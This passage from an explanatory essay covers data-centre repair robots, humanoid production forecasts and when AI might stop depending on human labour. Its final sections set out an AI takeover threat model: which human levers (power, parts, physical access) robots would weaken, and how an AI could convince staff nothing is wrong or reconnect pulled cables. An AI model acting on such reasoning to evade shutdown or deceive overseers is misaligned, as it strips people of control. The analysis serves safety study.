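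They also adapted the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The examples in the last column come from the machines described above.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians do everything by hand | Most repairs |
| 1 | A technician operates an automated device | The cleaning robot on its own |
| 2 | A robot does particular tasks while a person supervises or steers it | Watney's robots at Altoona |
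| 3 | A robot completes whole tasks with little supervision | Microsoft's two robots working together, if they seldom need help |
| 4 | Robots do every repair without supervision | None yet |

In 2024 the team said Level 4 was "many years away" for a whole data centre, but expected Levels 3 and 4 to come more easily once Level 2 worked. Meta's trials suggest that the industry is still working on Level 2 two years later. Level 2 doesn't work properly yet, so that expectation hasn't been tested.

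The design would also shift decisions about repairs from technicians to software. At present, software that detects a fault opens a ticket, and a technician decides what to do. In a self-maintaining data centre, the cloud software would schedule the repair, direct the robot and check the result. This has good engineering reasons behind it, such as letting the software move jobs off nearby servers before a robot disturbs their cables. None of it requires a general AI, but an AI that controlled the cloud software would also control the repair robots. Hong and colleagues mention security against such "complex and dynamic threats" only as a topic for future research.

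At Level 4, operators could also stop designing the halls around people. They could pack equipment more densely and use less energy, and the remaining staff would oversee the site from outside the halls. It would then be harder to return to human maintenance, because technicians might not be able to reach the equipment.

### What is in regular use, and what is only planned?

Moving heavy things along a known route is the easiest job to automate. TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks* reports that Meta has shown motorised carts from Jtec that can move loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kg. By 2023 the company also had inventory robots that planned their own routes. According to Novara Media, rack-moving machines now work at Meta sites in states including Iowa and Virginia.

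Outside Meta, the machines on sale do much narrower jobs. Tape libraries have used robotic arms to fetch cartridges for decades. Several companies sell robotic patch panels, which reconnect optical fibres inside a cabinet. Hong and colleagues don't count the panels as repair robots because they are meant to rearrange a network that already works. Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that switches fibres and checks that the new path is correct.

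| Stage | Machines | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Meta's rack movers and inventory robots; tape libraries; robotic patch panels | Carry, count or fetch things, or rearrange fibres |
| Pilot | Watney, ABB and Kinova machines at Meta | Swap cables, reseat parts, restart servers |
| Research | Microsoft's transceiver, cleaning and cable-parting robots; Nokia's mobile robot | Handle fibres and transceivers |
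| Plan | Meta's humanoids | No data-centre role announced |

Robots have also started doing construction work. Ten 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are driving nearly 1,000 steel beams a day into the ground at a solar farm in Louisiana, according to *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026). The farm will help power Hyperion, Meta's largest data-centre project. The machines are working at a useful scale, but repeatedly driving the same kind of beam into open ground is among the construction tasks best suited to machines.

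Humanoid robots are further from doing this work. Meta bought the start-up Assured Robot Intelligence in May 2026 as part of a major push to build humanoid technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). Meta praised the start-up's work on robots that predict and adapt to human behaviour, but that ability would be of little use in a server hall with no people in it.

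Hong and colleagues don't think humanoids suit most data-centre tasks. Racks can be 52 units (about 2.3 metres) high, and lifting heavy equipment out at head height is difficult even for a skilled person. Fingers are also poorly suited to the work, and technicians sometimes pull a transceiver out by its cable because they can't get a finger in to grip it. The team prefers many small robots that share parts, since these cost less and are easier to repair. Such robots would have to pass work to each other. DeepMind is developing software for this, and Hansen and Xu say its models let different kinds of robot communicate and hand over tasks.

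Microsoft's case is convincing for server halls but much weaker for the rest of the site. A gripper built for transceivers can't change a pump seal or connect a fuel hose, and an operator might not want to buy a separate machine for every job that comes up twice a year.

### Data centres in orbit

Some engineers want to put data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful but sending a technician would be extremely expensive. Robots would have to do nearly all the repairs. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works out how much maintenance such a data centre would need to keep running, without assuming that it would make money.

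The modelled cluster supplies one megawatt to its computers and has ten working units, one in reserve, and about 200 replaceable computing cartridges. Each year it would need about 70 interventions for parts that fail or wear out and 323 to 349 planned upgrades, or roughly 400 operations in all. These would take 560 to 700 hours of productive robot time. In principle, one robot working around the clock could look after 12 megawatts, though a real one would lose time to breakdowns, travel and waiting for parts.

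Most of that work is upgrading. An AI could keep its existing chips running with less than a fifth of the operations if it skipped the upgrades, at least until the hardware became too old to repair.

The robots would have to be reliable enough that no more than about one operation in 1,000 still needs outside help after they have retried, changed tools or handed over to another robot. For large systems, the target is closer to one in 10,000. Microsoft's transceiver robot failed in one trial out of six. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, four attempts would meet the looser target, because (1/6)⁴ is about one in 1,300. But the failures clustered at crowded ports, which would probably still be hard to reach on later attempts, so retrying would probably help less than this.

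Turyshev's design avoids some of these problems by using hardware that is easy for robots to handle, with standard connections and parts that come out as complete units. Operators on Earth could do the same. Hong and colleagues note that large data centres use tens of different transceiver designs, with handles that vary in shape, colour and stiffness, and they suggest redesigning the parts to suit robots. Such redesign might speed up automation as much as better robots would, though it wouldn't help with equipment already installed.

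Even the orbital plan has a role for people. The first cluster would have no crew, but as the system grew, occasional emergency visits could become worthwhile at tens of megawatts, and permanent staff at several hundred megawatts or more. These are model results, not forecasts. Crews become worthwhile because people can diagnose failures nobody planned for and adapt their tools to damaged parts, and the high fixed cost of keeping them alive is easier to justify on a bigger site.

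An orbital data centre would also depend heavily on Earth. Turyshev's nominal case needs about 6.6 tonnes of supplies per megawatt every year, with stocks of spares planned around deliveries every six months. Anyone who could stop the supply rockets would therefore have considerable leverage, even though a technician would find it hard to reach the data centre to switch it off.

### How capable are general-purpose robots?

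Most of the robots in these projects do only one job. A general AI in charge of maintenance would benefit from robots that can take on unfamiliar work. The best-known recent result in this area is the 96% success rate of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines, which shows that a humanoid can pick and pack car parts in a working factory.

The trial provides limited evidence about repairs because it was a proof of concept and picking and packing is a repetitive task. Mistakes in repairs can also do more harm than dropping a bracket, since a badly handled cable can take working servers offline. Small error rates add up over a long job. If a repair had ten steps and the robot completed each one 96% of the time, with no chance to retry, it would finish only 66% of repairs.

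The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, gives a better idea of which movements are difficult. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's own figures for the humanoid Apollo with two types of hand.

| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up from a shelf | Inspire | 76.3% |
| Pick up from a table | Inspire | 68.4% |
| Pick up from the floor | Inspire | 45.7% |
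| Unscrew a light bulb | SharpaWave | 92% |
| Screw in a light bulb | SharpaWave | 36% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | SharpaWave | 44% |
| Close a ziplock bag | SharpaWave | 40% |

The light bulb is the most relevant item. Removing a bulb takes much less precision than lining up its thread and screwing it back in, and unplugging a cable is likewise much easier than plugging it back in. A robot that could only unplug cables would leave a data centre worse off. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concluded from DeepMind's figures that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Version 2.5 may well be better at them, but packing car parts doesn't test the same skill.

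Language models not designed for robotics can now operate humanoids too, at least in simulation. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives them control of a simulated Unitree G1 and sets ten household and industrial tasks. In its results, published in November 2026 as *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This is impressive for a general-purpose model and suggests that the planning layer is improving quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the physical side of repairs. Simulators often get friction and bending cables wrong, and a failed episode can be reset, unlike a real technician's mistakes.

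A model's performance also depends heavily on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. None of the models it tested could control a humanoid without such a controller. For data-centre work, someone would therefore have to train a controller to handle cables first. Any sufficiently capable model could then use that software, so a breakthrough at one company could spread much faster than the same skill spreads among human technicians.

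### Does a repair robot need better hands?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid makers are wrong to try to teach robots hand skills mainly from videos of people at work. A video records where the fingers go but not what they feel. The palm and fingers of a human hand have about 17,000 touch receptors, and people whose fingertips are numb struggle with jobs as simple as lighting a match. Brooks says machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers already had good ways of capturing sound and pictures. They have nothing comparable for touch, so more video won't solve the problem.

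One reply is that a robot with a clever enough controller doesn't need a human sense of touch. Binder's example of amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which have no feeling, supports this less strongly than it first appears. The wearer can sense the pull of the cable through the harness, which is a crude form of force feedback.

Other sensors can also do part of the job. Microsoft's robot finds a port by measuring the force on a plug, which is far simpler than copying a fingertip. This result supports Brooks's claim that vision alone isn't enough, but counts against the idea that robots can't be dexterous until they have something close to a human hand. The chopstick tool needs no force sensing because its shape and movement keep the cables safe.

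In a data centre, unlike in most workplaces, software can also check the robot's repair. When a plug is properly seated, the network link usually comes up and the software detects it. If the link stays down, the robot can try again. The robot therefore doesn't have to judge by touch whether the repair worked, although a dirty or loose connection may work for a while and then fail.

Brooks's argument is therefore weaker for standard connectors than for the rest of the building's equipment. A technician who reaches behind a chiller to find a leaking joint by touch gets no signal from the network, and the joint wasn't designed for a robot's gripper.

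## How soon could robots replace the people AI depends on?

The robots now in data centres each do part of one job. AI would stop needing people only if machines could do every job in the AI production chain, including building and repairing the machines themselves. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty years. They disagree about how soon robots will be good enough and how long it would then take to build and deploy them.

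### What would make AI self-sufficient?

In an early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human were gone. For a while they could multiply without new hardware, by making their code efficient enough to fit more copies onto the same chips. After that they would need more chips and power plants. Once they had used up the easy sources of energy and raw materials, they would have to find others, and Cotra thinks this would eventually take science that people haven't discovered.

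The definition depends on both what the AI can do and which machines are in place. Cotra expects the machines to be in place soon after AI is capable enough, because AI companies and chip factories would race to automate their own work. She also expects a period when robots do much of the work, people do odd tasks throughout the chain, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

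In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones that any sector of the economy could pass. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess reached supremacy long ago, and a person paired with a chess program must now defer to it on every move to avoid losing to another program.

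The invented numbers below show how the milestones differ for a sector that makes 100 units a year with people and AIs working together.

| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 10 |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farm machinery produces nothing by itself, but Cotra thinks farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without it.

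Adequacy in AI production is slightly easier to reach than self-sufficiency. A production chain that made a few chips a year without people would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink if old chips failed faster than new ones arrived. At the failure rates in Meta's two training jobs, the chain would have to replace roughly 3% to 9% of its chips each year to keep the number of working chips steady. Outsiders might also not notice when the chain became adequate, since no company would hand over its factories to machines that could barely run them.

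The AI production chain matters more to the balance of power than any other sector. AI would still depend on the people who run power plants and chip factories even if robots took over all farming and nursing. But if robots took over the production chain, AI would no longer depend on anyone, even if people still did most of the world's physical work.

Cotra expects AI systems to take over AI research first. She thinks they may already be close to adequacy at it, and could reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including those used in mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

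The first step, full automation of AI research and development, is itself uncertain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of around 15%. The step from automated research to physical work seems even less certain. A better learner needs fewer examples of a pump repair, but someone still has to record those examples or let robots practise on real pumps, and pumps would still take just as long to fail.

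### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee gives less than a 10% chance that such a population will exist within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast largely on what happened to simpler robots. Six years before the discussion, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that thin margins held them back, along with the work of making them reliable and repairing them. His other example is Waymo, whose driverless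 car software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. It proved very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but they will still need years to replace most taxis.

Lee expects humanoids to have the same trouble. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

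Repairs matter even more without human mechanics, because the robots then have to fix each other. Suppose a robot runs for a week, or 168 hours, between breakdowns. If each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour, including the work of making the parts, the fleet spends about 12% of its working time on its own upkeep. At 170 hours per repair, the fleet couldn't keep up with its own breakdowns even if it did no other work.

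In his other main argument, Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with simple machines and hire someone for the rest. For most jobs, a simple machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, as long as a person sets the box of parts down next to it. If AI needed 20 million full-time workers, automating 99% of their work would still leave enough for 200,000 people, and automating 99.9% would leave enough for 20,000. Either would be an enormous change, but AI would still depend on people.

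Cotra replies that the robots' AI is probably a bigger obstacle than their hardware. Factories already make thousands of humanoids, and better AI could make those same machines useful. She also expects automation to become more general. Chess and arithmetic each needed their own program, but later a single broad kind of training produced systems that could write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions. If robots improve in the same way, nobody will have to build a special machine for each remaining task.

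She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. AI companies like new technology, don't sell a heavily regulated consumer product, and could buy suppliers that automated too slowly.

That last reply is more convincing for AI companies than for the rest of the chain. Grid operators, pipeline companies and mines are cautious for good reasons, and many are heavily regulated. Starship is a weak precedent, though, because there is far more money in chips and electricity than in delivering food. Waymo is a better precedent, and its experience suggests that getting from a machine that usually works to one that can work unsupervised may take many years, even with plenty of funding.

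Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might skip today's kind of robot by designing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way to do this, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build an artificial bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one.

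Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids made each year, and how well general-purpose robot software copes with small changes in its surroundings. If that software stopped improving, she would push back her forecast for robots. She would also look for machines of any shape taking over more tasks at TSMC and in power plants. Lee cares more about humanoids, and above all about their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could fit bigger knobs to other machines. If robots kept improving but few were humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

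### How many humanoids are companies making now?

The number of humanoid robots is rising, but counts for 2025 differ widely. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) uses a figure from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which covers only industrial and professional service use. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped that year, according to Fortune (2026), and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a still higher total.

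Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, estimated about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, write that a Chinese industry committee reported more than 40,000 from China alone. The committee's figure may be so much higher because it uses a looser definition of a humanoid or of a shipment.

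DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Counterpoint. Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids between July and September, bringing the total for the first nine months of 2026 to over 38,000. In August, Counterpoint projected more than 50,000 for the full year. That would be just over three times its figure for 2025, or a doubling about every seven months.

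Single companies can grow faster than this. Agibot, the largest maker, took more than two years to raise its production capacity from zero to 5,000 robots, then six months to reach 15,000, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The company's head of supply chain largely credits the faster growth to new suppliers that already knew how to manufacture at scale. About 60% of the suppliers added last year were listed companies or came from the car industry.

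However, most of these robots aren't replacing anyone. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or producing training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers are still at the trial stage, often with fewer than ten humanoids and never as many as 100.

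On numbers alone, Lee should move a little towards Cotra's view, but evidence on cost and repairs would matter more to him. Watching a robot dance at a shopping centre for an afternoon tells us little about how often it would break down in a factory.

### How fast could production grow?

The most detailed study of this is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, so that demand is almost unlimited. They estimate how many robots could be built, first from past surges in production and then from the supply of factories and parts. They assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

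Their starting point is output in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, including military |

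If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach roughly 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it is much easier to double from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and because few buyers so far want humanoids for useful work. They assume the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. Reaching 200,000 looks achievable, because Counterpoint's latest quarter is equivalent to about 64,000 a year and output would have to double only about every ten months from there.

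The past surges include American fighter planes and tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Humanoid output that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a similar shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of growth at that rate would take output from 200,000 humanoids a year to about 10 to 30 million.

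The estimate based on factories and parts is lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a humanoid factory in China could take six to nine months with unlimited money. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, around 40,000 people to build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 to staff them.

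Most parts would not limit the production of humanoid robots. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. The exception is the high-precision gear reducer, which connects a motor to a joint and lowers the speed to increase the force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. In the study's basic design, six are planetary reducers, of which the world makes about 3 million a year, and four are cycloidal reducers, of which it makes about 2 million. At those rates, the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other customers.

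That cap should rise, because making reducers takes far less precision than making chips, and Chinese companies are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think current plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, and that a demand shock could raise this to between 5 and 15 million. Better hands would offset some of this growth because they need more reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if most makers did the same, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. The number of robots the world could build therefore depends partly on whether repair robots need humanlike hands, which is disputed.

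Denain and Rivière consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that the demand shock arrives at the end of 2027.

Market forecasts, which don't assume such a shock, are lower. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 humanoids to ship in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. The difference roughly measures how much depends on the robots becoming useful.

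### Would a few million robots be enough?

The number of people robots could replace depends on how many robots exist, rather than how many are built each year. If output grows at a steady percentage rate from *a* to *b* robots a year over *T* years, the total built is (*b* − *a*) × *T* / ln(*b*/*a*). The table applies this formula to the three years from the end of 2027, starting at 200,000 robots a year. Its last column assumes that output stays flat in 2028 while companies build factories, and then catches up.

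| Output at the end of 2030 | Total built, steady growth | Total built, flat in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million a year | 3.1 million | 2.3 million |
| 10 million a year | 7.5 million | 5.2 million |

Some of these would have stopped working by then. If robots lasted two years on average and failed at random, about 2.1 million of the 3.1 million would still be running at the end of 2030.

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. If that means 20 million and each robot replaces one worker, even 7.5 million robots would fall well short. But robots won't replace workers one for one, because several factors affect how many are needed, some raising the number and others lowering it.

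A robot can work nights and weekends, so one that worked three shifts a day at human speed would do the work of three people. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, a robot working three shifts would do the work of one and a half people, before subtracting time for charging and repairs. On that basis, 7.5 million robots could do the work of about 11 million people.

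Many robots would have much less to do. One kept at a remote mine or substation in case a machine failed might stand idle most of the week. The AI industry would also have to compete with warehouses, farms and households for robots. If the AI production chain got a tenth of the 7.5 million, it would have 750,000.

The number of humanoids needed could also be far smaller than the number of people. Some of Cotra's tens of millions of people do planning, design and management, which a general AI could do without a body. Fixed arms, driverless trucks and other specialised machines could do much of the physical work. Humanoids would then be needed only for the tasks those machines can't do, which are also likely to be the hardest for humanoids.

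A few million humanoids could therefore greatly reduce the number of people AI needs and still leave it needing some. Whether it needs 10 million people or 10,000 depends on which tasks remain for them, not only on the number of robots.

### What if robots build the robots?

Robots that build more robots could close a shortfall like this quickly. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it presents as a rough research note, the research organisation Forethought describes a feedback loop in which robot factories make more and better robot factories. It expects this to unfold in three stages:

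1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while an AI tells them how, perhaps through a phone with a camera and microphone.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Extremely small machines build things, and because small things are quicker to make, they multiply much faster.

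Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better management might then triple it. Moving office workers into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

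Each of these factors looks generous. Top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and an AI advising workers through an earpiece wouldn't provide the equipment. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker to a factory wouldn't double the manual workforce, and the office workers who moved would need tools and machines. An AI might still push the best workers beyond what anyone manages today, which Forethought gives as a reason to round up, but a gain of two or three times seems easier to defend than ten.

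However large this gain is, AI would still depend on people, because they would still be doing all the work. But individual workers would be easier to replace with other people, since the expertise would be in the AI's instructions. The second stage could also come sooner, because people directed by AI could build robot factories faster.

For the second stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate that a population of robots would take about a year to double if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

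One approach is to estimate how quickly factories could produce more factories. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, they would double their stock in about two years (5.4/2.6). Running factories day and night would shorten that time, as would abundant AI management, which Forethought thinks could make the process two to four times faster. Slow construction and labour costs would lengthen it. With these adjustments, the estimated doubling time is a year or less.

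The other way to make the estimate is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000. If each robot cost $100,000, it would earn enough to buy another in five months. But that price assumes existing factory space, and doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

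Both routes depend on robots being able to do everything a person can, which Lee doubts. The second also values the robot at today's wages, which would fall if millions of tireless robots competed for the same jobs. The fall in wages would matter to the investors paying for the robots, but not to an AI that wanted more of them for its own purposes.

Counting only factories also makes the doubling time look too short, because factories need metals, electricity and transport. Mines, power plants and railways generally tie up more capital for each dollar of output than factories do. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argued similarly that tooling and supply chains have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing. Energy also limits how fast the industry can grow. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry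 that ran only on its own panels couldn't double in much less than a year without better panels.

Forethought answers that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or used less. But the world economy has never doubled in close to a year, so this history is better evidence that people solve shortages than that they solve them quickly. The note is also less confident than its headline number suggests. Its appendix concludes that early doubling times would be "a few years, rather than months or decades", and says the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

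Growth could then speed up as companies learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought expects, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, a middle value, and the number of robots initially doubles in a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. There would then be 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. Forethought estimates the eventual limit by comparing robots with fruit flies and rats, and suggests it might be a doubling every few days or weeks. Estimates that far out are little more than speculation, since robots need motors, magnets and chips rather than the sugar and protein that insects grow from.

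The early doublings matter more for whether AI still needs people. Going from the 3.1 million robots of the lower Epoch case to 20 million takes about 2.7 doublings. With a constant one-year doubling time, that would happen in 2033. If each doubling took three years, it would happen in early 2039, and at the recent six-year pace, in about 2047. These dates also require robots that can do most manual work by the end of 2027. That looks optimistic, because Google DeepMind's robots could screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time in 2026. Each year of delay would make the other dates about a year later.

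## How does needing people restrain an AI?

As long as robots can do only part of the work, an AI that attacked people would be attacking its own maintenance staff. This dependence is why AI Impacts thinks killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI. In steps, the argument is:

1. The AI has long-term goals, so it has to keep running to achieve them.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, cooling and spare parts.
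3. Only people can supply all of these.
4. Open conflict would kill those people, drive them away or make them stop work.
5. The AI would therefore lose by fighting people, even if it beat them.

Robots make an AI less dependent on people. Each job they take over reduces what the AI would lose in a conflict with people, and a self-sufficient AI would not be harmed by losing its human workforce.

Relying on an AI's need for people is appealing because it doesn't require the AI to have good goals. Nobody can yet look inside a model and confirm its goals, but an engineer can check whether a robot can replace a power transformer. But the restraint can disappear without any change in how the AI behaves. A misaligned AI that cooperated only because it needed its technicians could look just like a well-aligned one until it stopped needing them.

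The argument applies only to an AI that cares whether it survives and knows how much it depends on people. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care, though it would also have less reason to seek power. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do could start a conflict that ended with many people dead and its own servers off.

Some people think the restraint could last indefinitely. The online essay *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* argues that replacing people might never make economic sense, because they repair and copy themselves and consist of very common materials. It suggests watching for a fully automated data centre that can keep going without a global supply chain. That is a sensible warning sign, but the economic claim is doubtful, because humanoids may eventually cost less to run than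 most people need to live on. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs $18 an hour to run today and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories make enough of them.

### Which levers would robots weaken?

People could put pressure on an AI in several ways, and robots affect some more than others. The times below are based on the earlier rough estimates of how long equipment runs unattended.

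| Lever | How soon it would hurt the AI | Effect of maintenance robots |
|---|---|---|
| Stop maintaining the data centre | Weeks to months, probably when cooling fails | Weaken it most, once they can service pumps and chillers as well as servers |
| Cut the power | Minutes to two days, depending on backup | None, unless robots also run the power supply or can reach the switches |
| Withhold spare parts | Weeks to years | Weaken it a little, because robots can salvage parts but not make them |
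| Enter the building and disconnect machines | At once | None at first, but robots could reconnect the machines or block the way |

Stopping work or withholding parts puts pressure on the AI only while it needs people. Even after that, people can shut it down by cutting the power or entering the building, as long as they can reach a switch or a cable. A robot that only repairs servers therefore does little to protect an AI from someone with access to the main breaker.

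That could change as robots become more general. A robot that can reseat a loose cable can also plug in one that a person has just pulled out, and a humanoid that can open doors and climb stairs could switch a breaker back on. A breaker is a more dependable way to cut the power if it is in a substation outside the data centre's fence, run by the grid operator's own crew.

The levers also differ in how many people it takes to use them. A strike needs most of the staff to join and takes weeks to hurt a data centre, which gives the owner time to hire replacements. One person can open a breaker, but a manager can order that person not to, or an AI can convince them that nothing is wrong. Both actions affect the hospitals and banks that use the same servers. None of the levers helps unless someone realises there is a reason to use it.

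Some penalties don't depend on the AI needing people for maintenance. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) lists fines, caps on electricity and computing power, loss of internet access, and forfeiture of a bond the AI has posted to guarantee good behaviour. In the paper's simplest model, an AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it, and it buys if the punishment for theft would be worse than paying the price. An AI with maintenance robots could still face these penalties, but people would have to be able to enforce them. A cap on electricity, for example, works only to the extent that people control the supply.

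Robots also give people a new way to restrain the AI, because they need charging, software and replacement joints. If people still make the joints, they can withhold them, and the AI loses its means of repair as the robots wear out. An AI that replaced 200 technicians with 50 robots would depend on a robot factory instead of the technicians.

### When would an AI gain by seizing power?

A lever restrains a misaligned AI only if it changes which option looks best to that AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this choice in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He gives three sets of conditions for an AI to seek power in a dangerous way:

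- **Agency.** The AI makes plans, carries them out consistently, and considers plans that involve seizing power.
- **Motivation.** It cares about results in the world, far enough ahead for it to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Taken as a whole, seizing power looks better to it than the best alternative.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or come close, because companies want AI that can manage long projects by itself. He is much less sure about the incentives, which depend on how likely the AI thinks it is to succeed and on four attitudes: how satisfied it is with the best peaceful option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it fears failing.

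His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. She would have to lie, steal, and live abroad under a false name, and if the theft failed she might go to prison. Even if she would love $10 million, she may prefer to keep her job.

Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk skips this weighing-up by assuming that an AI could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI wouldn't need to worry about failure, and it could choose a route that avoided anything it disliked doing. Almost any use for more power would then be reason enough to take over. Robots could bring an AI closer to having that many easy routes.

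A toy model shows how dependence on people enters the calculation. The numbers are invented and illustrate the logic only. The AI gains by attacking if

p × s × U − (1 − p) × c > b

where

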